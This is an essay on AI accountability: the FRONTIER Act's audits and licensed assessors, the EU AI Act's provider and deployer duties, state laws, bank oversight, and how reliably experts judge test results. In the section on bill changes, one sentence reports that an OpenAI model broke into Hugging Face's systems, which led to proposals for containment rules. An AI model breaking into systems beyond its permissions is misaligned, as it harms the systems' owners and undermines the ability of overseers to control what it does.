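A compliance audit checks whether an organisation has kept its own rules, so it would catch the head nurse's change to the sepsis alarm. It would not show whether the committee's setting of 40 was sensible. The hospital needs an adequacy assessment for that, in which the reviewer judges whether the rules are good enough.

Compliance audits are easier than adequacy assessments, but they are weak when the organisation writes its own rules, because vague promises are easy to keep. Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards that others wrote. An adequacy assessment also avoids it, but the reviewer must judge how much risk is acceptable.

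The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. Large developers are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

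### One model under the July text

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model that knows a lot of virology. Congress has already made the first judgement by defining which risks count as catastrophic. The bill has the same thresholds as California's SB 53, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon.

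The assessor then chooses its methods and, to get a licence, submits a plan that lists the benchmarks and metrics it proposes to use and explains how it will keep them up to date. For this model, it might propose a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures and a trial in which novices attempt harmless experiments with the model's help. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department decides whether every part of the plan is adequate and whether the assessor is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers, presumably virologists in this case, advise on granting and revoking licences.

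The developer writes its own framework and identifies its "risk thresholds". These are closer to capability thresholds, because the developer uses them to decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The under secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill does not prescribe any particular threshold. Suppose the developer decides that a model is dangerous if it outscores 80% of virologists on the laboratory questions. Its model outscores 70%, so the developer releases it.

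Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, nobody outside the company has to approve a model's release. The assessor must report at least every six months. If a model comes out a month after one report, people could be using it for five months before the next report.

Suppose the assessor reports that 80% was too high, because a model that outscores 70% of virologists already gives a novice better advice than most experts could. It recommends stricter screening of conversations. The developer and the under secretary get the report at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor then has 7 more days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must send that opinion to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

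The developer could still refuse to change anything. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying the assessor access or missing a report, but the bill contains no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. The under secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend use of the model, even inside the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, explains that a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and that the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding.

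If an assessor has verified a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate, the under secretary must revoke the assessor's licence. The assessor can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, but it may also tempt them to recommend every correction they can think of to protect their licences.

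| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which harms are catastrophic | Congress |
| Which capabilities are dangerous | The developer, through its own thresholds |
| Which metrics the assessor uses | The assessor, with the under secretary's approval |
| Whether to release the model | The developer |
| Whether the safeguards are adequate | The assessor, in an opinion |
| Whether to suspend the model | The Secretary of Commerce |

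### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The assessor has to judge the safeguards against a definition. They are acceptable if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The obvious way to apply this is to multiply probability by harm. If B is the model's yearly benefit, H the harm from a catastrophe and p its yearly probability, the safeguards are acceptable when

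p × H < B, or p < B / H

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a year to its users, and the only danger is an attack that would kill 1,000 people. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at a little over $10 million when assessing regulations. At $10 million each, 1,000 deaths amount to $10 billion, so the highest acceptable chance of the model causing such an attack is 10% a year. A government that set the limit at 1 in 10,000 would be 1,000 times as strict. If the model were worth $2 billion a year, the 10% limit would rise to 20%, so more useful models would be allowed to be more dangerous.

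Few assessors would approve a 10% yearly chance of mass death, but to reject it they would have to depart from this simple sum. The definition allows several ways to do this but doesn't require any of them. Assessors could count only the benefits that existing models don't already provide. If the new model adds just $10 million a year in benefits, the limit falls to 0.1%. They could also treat 1,000 deaths in one attack as worse than 1,000 separate deaths, or give less weight to benefits that go to the developer's customers while everyone else shares the risk.

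The definition also does not require a developer to keep reducing a risk once the benefits outweigh it. Unlike a British nuclear operator in a similar position, the developer would not have to spend $1 million to halve the risk. The comparison counts all of a model's benefits but only catastrophic harms. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each, none of the 400 deaths would count as catastrophic harm, so the assessor's verdict would not reflect them, though other laws might deal with them.

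Two honest assessors could therefore agree on every test result but disagree on whether the model passes. A virologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but has no special authority to decide how much benefit justifies a death. The July text leaves that judgement largely to a private firm.

### Changes to the bill

The July text revised part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The sponsors cut the time for reporting a serious safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours and gave the Secretary the power to suspend a model. They also left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers. That omission could matter to an assessor, because employees may know about problems that are not in the company's records.

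After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the cosponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he was also pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

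The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including outside audits. Rep. Trahan's staff named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it targeted. By early December the bill would no longer have overridden stronger state laws. It has not become law and, like the other federal bills, will probably lapse in January.

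### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

That change matters most for Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will probably be closer to compliance audits than adequacy assessments, because SB 315 belongs to a family of state laws under which developers write their own frameworks.

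The White House has a faster but looser scheme, a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls were working, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

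A task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines in a statement on the social network X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
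- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Checking whether controls work goes further than checking whether the company has installed them. But a control can work as intended and still leave too much risk, and the accord gives the auditor no measure of how much risk is acceptable.

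| Scheme | What the reviewer judges | Who sets the standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | The developer, above a federal minimum | Bill |
| Illinois SB 315, yearly audit from 2028 | Probably much the same | Mostly the developer | Law |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | The developer | Voluntary |
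| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Congress in outline, the assessor in detail | Bill |

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In most of these schemes, the developer hires its own reviewer. Outside experts can be less independent than they sound. For example, the seven pathologists who re-read Dow's dioxin slides did so at the paper industry's request. Their reading may have been the best one, but people who lived near paper mills had some reason to question it.

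Financial auditing offers the best-known warning. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year, after keeping large debts out of accounts that Andersen had approved. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI assessors lack the agreed standards and decades of practice that these auditors had.

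The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the findings. The under secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors. These measures would stop an outright payment for a good result, but an assessor may still judge a client leniently in the hope of keeping it.

A developer can benefit from choosing its own assessor even if everyone is honest. Suppose that each of five honest assessors has a 20% chance of passing a model that ought to fail, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that can find out what each of them thinks before hiring one therefore raises its chance of a pass from 20% to about 67%. The vaguer the standard, the more the assessors' opinions will vary and the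 more a developer gains by choosing among them.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary calling for rules for auditors under the White House accord, argues that a credible audit market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument is sound, though an auditor has an obvious interest in making it. Unless someone checks the reports, a firm that spends six months testing a model will struggle to compete with one that offers a signed report in two weeks.

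An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports much more truthful. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The share of these factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution limit fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

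This is strong evidence that the problem lies partly in how auditors are hired, though the experiment changed several things together. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again, while a second assessor who estimates a lower risk of a biological attack has not shown that the first was wrong. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill does not make such checks routine, and the developer would still choose its main assessor.

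Assessors would also be immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, unless wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks of AI requires "robust legal liability" along with regulation, and the immunity would reduce that liability. The main penalty left for a careless assessor would be losing its licence. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient firm could keep its licence for years if nobody repeated its assessments.

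### Access, experts and methods

An assessor can only judge what it is allowed to see, and the FRONTIER Act is fairly strong on access. Licensed assessors would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any important limits on what they could examine. The yearly auditors would have similar access, but the developer could stop them from taking notes or copying documents. Such restrictions are understandable when the documents explain how to get round a model's protections, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work later.

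Assessors also need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. For example, Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. An assessor who arrived six months later could read the company's published explanation, but would need emails and meeting notes from that week to tell whether the approaching release had influenced the change. The bill would require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to their framework, so a developer would have time to replace its real reason with a more acceptable one.

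The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Many people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that build them, or used to. A rule strict enough to stop people from assessing their former colleagues would also exclude some of the best candidates. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft later crashed. The employees had the necessary knowledge and access, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

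Under the July text, very large developers would not have to retain a licensed assessor until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one able to take a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one firm qualified, the developers would all depend on it, and the under secretary would find it awkward to revoke its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there were and how independent they were, which would reveal a shortage but not produce more trained assessors.

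Immature methods create a similar difficulty. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find the assessor's plan adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. No current test can ensure that, so the under secretary would have to either take the word literally and license nobody, or read it loosely and officially approve methods that might not work.

Supporters can reply that developers already rely on these methods, and that licensing would at least make assessors explain and update them. The under secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes an assessor's methods obsolete. The rules on coverage are less flexible. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary may raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models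 will fall outside the assessors' remit.

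## The view that responsibility should be divided by role

Some people would hold each AI actor responsible for what it knows and controls, because a licensed assessor could learn everything a developer knows about a model and still not know how a particular hospital will use it. The developer would be responsible for the system's properties and for stating its limits honestly. The deployer would be responsible for whether the system suits its own staff, patients or customers.

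There is an economic argument for this. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose that software for screening job applications misreads foreign nursing certificates. The developer should fix this, because it could do so once for €200,000, while 500 hospitals checking certificates by hand at €5,000 each would spend €2.5 million. But each hospital should decide whether applicants need night-shift experience, because it already knows what its wards need and the developer would have to ask all 500.

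The software industry also supports dividing responsibility by role. In 2024, Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, objected that NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of general-purpose models were aimed mostly at developers. They wanted deployers, and the firms between developers and deployers, to share the responsibility, which is obviously in software companies' interest. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, announced in January 2025, added material for other actors but kept developers as the main audience. That seems right for this kind of harm, because a deployer such as a hospital can do very little to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a virus.

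### A recruitment tool under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties by role in more detail than most laws. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications. The Act uses the term "provider" for a developer that sells a system under its own name. Suppose a provider sells software that scores nurses' applications from 0 to 100, and a public hospital wants to use it to decide whom to interview.

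Article 9 requires the company to test the software against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but a limit that allows for the uncertainty of a test would presumably count. The company might decide in advance that it must be 95% sure the software finds at least 90% of suitable applications. Experienced recruiters pick out 1,000 suitable applications from past years, and the software finds 920 of them. The company can be 95% sure that the true share is above about 90.5%, so the software passes. If the software had found 92 out of 100, it would have failed despite the same 92% rate, because the true share could plausibly be as low as 86%.

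The company has to set the limit beforehand, but it still chooses the limit, the metric and the recruiters who decide which applicants count as suitable.

The average also hides a difference between groups. The software found 160 of the 200 suitable applicants who had taken a career break of more than a year (80%), compared with 760 of the other 800 (95%). If most of the people with career breaks are mothers, women will miss out on jobs because of the software. Under Article 9, the company must reduce such risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the risks it can't remove, and give deployers the information they need. The company retrains the software, which then finds 176 of the 200 suitable applicants with career breaks (88%) in a fresh set of the same size, and still finds 760 of the others.

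The company must now ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for this and does not specify who makes the judgement. In practice the company judges its own product, because the Act lets developers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Regulators can inspect the software later.

Article 15 requires the company to state in the instructions how accurate the software is and which metrics it used. The company could truthfully write that the software finds 93.6% of suitable applicants, but the hospital would learn more from the figure for people with career breaks, which is 88%. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover performance on particular groups "when appropriate".

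Official standards could eventually make these judgements less open-ended, because a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the others.

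The hospital's duties are mostly in Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight of the software to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the software, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the software. If it has reason to think the software endangers applicants' rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the regulator, and stop using it.

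The hospital is well placed to do most of this. For instance, it knows that a third of its applicants trained abroad, so it can ask whether the developer's test included foreign certificates. It also knows how much time its staff have. If the software rejects 1,400 of 2,000 applicants and a personnel officer spends two minutes on each rejection, checking them all takes almost 47 hours. An officer who has the authority to overrule the software but only one free afternoon can check about 120 of them.

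Article 27 adds an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the software, the hospital must describe how and how often it will be used, whom the software could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital must send the results to the regulator but does not need approval. A private company hiring office staff with the same software would not have to do this, although its rejected applicants could lose just as much.

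The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended some of the rules for deployers. Developers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems may also process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The regulation's stated reason, that deployers' own actions can cause bias, is a good one. The hospital, for example, might cause bias by setting a cutoff that excludes most applicants with career breaks. The regulation allows the hospital to look for this bias but does not require it to.

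### When the buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

The last of these is easy to do by accident. If the hospital has a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and the personnel office starts using it to rank job applicants, the hospital becomes the provider of a recruitment system. It then has to test the system, judge the remaining risk and declare the accuracy. This is consistent with dividing responsibility by knowledge and control, since the chatbot's developer may not know about the new use, although the hospital knows very little about how the chatbot was trained.

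The European Union's amendments therefore require the original developer to give the new provider, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer that fails to cooperate could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

However, the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and a cautious developer will probably include it. A hospital that changed the system anyway would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

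Changing the cutoff is a less clear case. If the instructions recommend 60 and the hospital uses 80, it has departed from the instructions but has probably not modified the software enough to become its provider. If the instructions allow any value between 50 and 90, the hospital chooses the cutoff and bears much of the responsibility for the result.

### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because the standards were late and the national authorities were not ready.

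| System | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and the Act's other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

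The hospital's sepsis alarm would probably be in the second row. "Older" means the system was on the market before the duties began. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. A company that launched its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Few software companies will want to go long without improving a product, but some may hurry to release one before the deadline.

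### Bank examiners and bought models

American bank regulators concentrate on the deployer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. It gives OCC examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of SI, the federal government's new name for AI. Many banks buy their models, so examiners often assess banks that did not build the systems they rely on.

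The OCC suggests that banks could tighten their controls as the potential harm from failure grows, however simple or advanced the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach emphasises how the technology is used, which the bank knows better than its supplier does.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains how a bank might divide responsibility by role. Before deployment, the bank may record what the system is for, what it is not for, what it can access and when a person must step in. Directors and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use. The bank can then set metrics and thresholds according to how much harm a failure would cause and how fast the system changes. These steps are optional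 because the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

The OCC lists vendor risk under assurance, along with testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. Assurance means evidence that the controls keep working, so the grouping suggests that a vendor's promise is not enough. In 2011 US banking regulators asked for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. If a bank buys a lending model, staff outside the lending team might run it on the bank's past loans and compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. The EU's Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor its recruitment software, but it does not require anyone outside the personnel office to question the decision to use it.

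The rules on challenge have become weaker for the newest models, because the principles in the regulators' 2026 model-risk guidance do not apply to generative or agentic systems. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomed the removal of rules that did not fit large language models but warned against putting nothing in their place. It predicted that examiners would still ask a bank what its effective challenge was. The November framework partly fills this gap by giving examiners questions to ask, but banks still have no binding standard to meet.

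Liability to customers is clearer. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a proposal of 11 September under which banks would remain liable for what outside firms do when carrying out regulated banking activities for them. If a vendor's model unlawfully rejected a loan application, the applicant could complain to the bank without having to work out which company made the mistake.

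### Colorado's second law

Colorado tried something closer to the EU's approach. Its law of May 2024, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document their systems' limits, while deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and offer people an appeal.

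The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It is narrower and drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions such as hiring, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

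An applicant for a nursing job in Denver will therefore be able to find out more about a rejection, but the hospital will not have to assess the software's impact beforehand. The new law still gives developers and deployers separate duties, but these are mostly duties to disclose information.

### When everyone has done their part

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that some risks may go unaddressed because each party relies on another to handle them. Suppose the developer of the recruitment software accepted the 88% figure for applicants with career breaks because it expected a person to check the rejections, while the hospital gave that person only one afternoon because the declared accuracy was 93.6%. A good nurse could then lose an interview without anyone having made an obvious mistake.

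The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top can mean blaming someone who could not have known about the problem. Blaming the whole group treats the person who objected the same as the person who caused the harm.

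He proposed judging each person's own contribution. Officials are responsible if what they did, or failed to do, was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse people who should have known better. On this test, the hospital manager who allowed four hours for a 47-hour task bears considerable responsibility. So does the developer, if it had reason to doubt that customers would check every rejection. The personnel officer has a fairly good excuse.

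Responsibility can still be assigned when many people contributed to a decision, but someone has to reconstruct who knew what, which takes records, time and access to both organisations. A rejected applicant has none of these, and NIST's statement that all AI actors share responsibility does not help her find the manager.

Sharing responsibility can also make each person's check worse. If three people each have a 90% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If each works less hard because the other two are also checking, and their chances of noticing it fall to 50%, the chance that all three miss it rises to 12.5%, which is higher than the 10% chance that one careful person working alone would miss it.

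### Blaming the nearest person

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

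One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room went out, and operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

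The driver was at fault, and Elish's idea should not excuse every operator. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and Uber had designed a system that depended on one person doing so. The EU's requirement to assign oversight to a competent person carries a similar danger. If the hospital names the personnel officer as overseer and gives her one afternoon, her name on the form will make her easy to blame.

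### What a buyer can find out

Dividing responsibility by knowledge works badly when one party has most of the knowledge. The hospital usually cannot see the recruitment software's training data, and it may not learn when the developer changes the underlying model. If it has only the instructions, its judgement that the software is suitable largely repeats the developer's.

The hospital can learn something about the software without seeing its code. Before buying, it could run the software on last year's applications, or submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break. If the application with the break regularly scores 15 points lower, the hospital has found a problem. It would need the developer's permission to run these tests, so it should ask before signing the contract.

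Small numbers are harder to overcome. Suppose 40 suitable applicants with career breaks apply to the hospital in a year, and the software finds 35 of them. That is 87.5%, almost exactly what the developer's test predicted, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. The developer could get a much better estimate by combining results from a hundred hospitals. A fixed division, in which the developer tests before the sale and the deployer monitors afterwards, would therefore leave the deployer with a job the developer could do better.

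### Unclear roles in an emergency

The division of roles matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI recruitment agent starts sending rejection letters to people who never applied. The hospital can shut down the email account, the software company can undo its latest update, and the developer of the underlying model may be the only one with the logs needed to work out what happened. If they have not agreed beforehand who does what, each may spend the first few hours waiting for the others.

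At NIST's incident workshop on 14 May 2026, a panel discussed roles and responsibilities for AI agents. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, describes separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. For future work, NIST lists clearer responsibilities, help for developers to prepare for incidents, better evidence collection and more information sharing.

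The workshop is decent evidence that practitioners consider the roles unclear, though it did not measure how often this has delayed a response. It also suggests that making the developer responsible for the model and the deployer responsible for the setting is too simple for an agent whose behaviour depends on both. NIST has not yet proposed a division of responsibility.

### Making somebody answerable

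Naming a decision-maker is the simplest remedy. British law has made senior bank managers personally responsible for defined parts of their banks since 2016. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The supplier, a sister company, had told TSB it was ready. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly.

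Abarca could have demanded better evidence that the supplier's code worked, even though nobody expected him to have written it. A hospital executive who approves recruitment software is in a similar position. Naming a responsible person works only if that person has the power to delay or refuse the purchase. Otherwise the organisation has only chosen in advance who will be its moral crumple zone, the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

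Contracts can settle many details the law leaves open, such as who pays for testing, how much notice the developer gives of an update, and who investigates a complaint. When the developer of a high-risk system builds it from another company's model, the European Union requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the developer needs. But a small hospital has little bargaining power against a large software company, and may have to accept terms that leave it with most of the liability. Colorado's new law limits this by preventing developers and deployers from using a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other.

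Applicants are not parties to these contracts, so they need a separate legal claim. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that more than 100 employers that used its screening software had rejected him. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary and did not find discrimination, but it means that a developer cannot assume that only its customers will face claims from rejected applicants.

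Disclosure duties address the buyer's ignorance directly. Once the developer has disclosed that its software finds only 88% of suitable applicants with career breaks, the hospital can arrange to check those applications by hand, and it can no longer claim that it did not know. But a developer can disclose only the failures it has discovered, and it can use disclosure to get rid of responsibility. A 200-page list of every conceivable failure would protect the developer in court, but the hospital would learn very little from it about which failures to expect.

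Product liability gives developers a reason to look for such failures. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, because the victim does not have to work out each company's share of the responsibility.

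A threshold is still needed under the directive. Suppose a septic patient is harmed because a hospital's alarm stays silent. The developer had declared that the alarm catches 85% of cases at a setting of 40, so one miss does not show that it is defective. The court has to decide what level of safety people were entitled to expect, and in effect sets an acceptance threshold after the accident. If the alarm would have sounded at 40 but the head nurse had raised the setting to 60, the patient would probably have a stronger case against the hospital under national negligence law.

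The directive does not help the rejected nurse, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to get evidence for other kinds of claim, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The nurse can still sue the hospital under equality law. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove that there was none, and for that it will need information from the developer.

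## How reliably experts judge test results

Whoever is responsible by law or contract for deciding whether an AI system is trustworthy enough usually needs someone to interpret the tests. A hospital committee asks a physician, a regulator asks a virologist, and a judge hears expert witnesses. NIST says that subject matter experts can help with this, but how useful they are depends on the task.

For the sepsis alarm, a physician might design a test that resembles work on a general ward, judge from the results whether the alarm detects sepsis well enough, or estimate how many deaths it would prevent in a year. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

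### Formulas and clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining the same information. To predict whether a prisoner will break parole, a psychologist can read the file and form an overall impression, or a clerk can enter a few facts from it, such as age and number of past offences, into a formula based on earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that allowed a comparison, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

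In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts' experience did not eliminate the difference. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

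Expert judgements are unreliable partly because people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a study of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists rated several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients survived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of the separate features did better, because the pathologists could recognise the features that mattered but combined them poorly.

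This research counts against using judgement to combine evidence, but not against using it to choose values. Researchers could show that formulas predicted parole violations better than human judgement did because the researchers eventually learned who had broken parole. No later outcome can establish that a missed case of sepsis is as bad as nine false alarms.

Meehl also allowed an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions.

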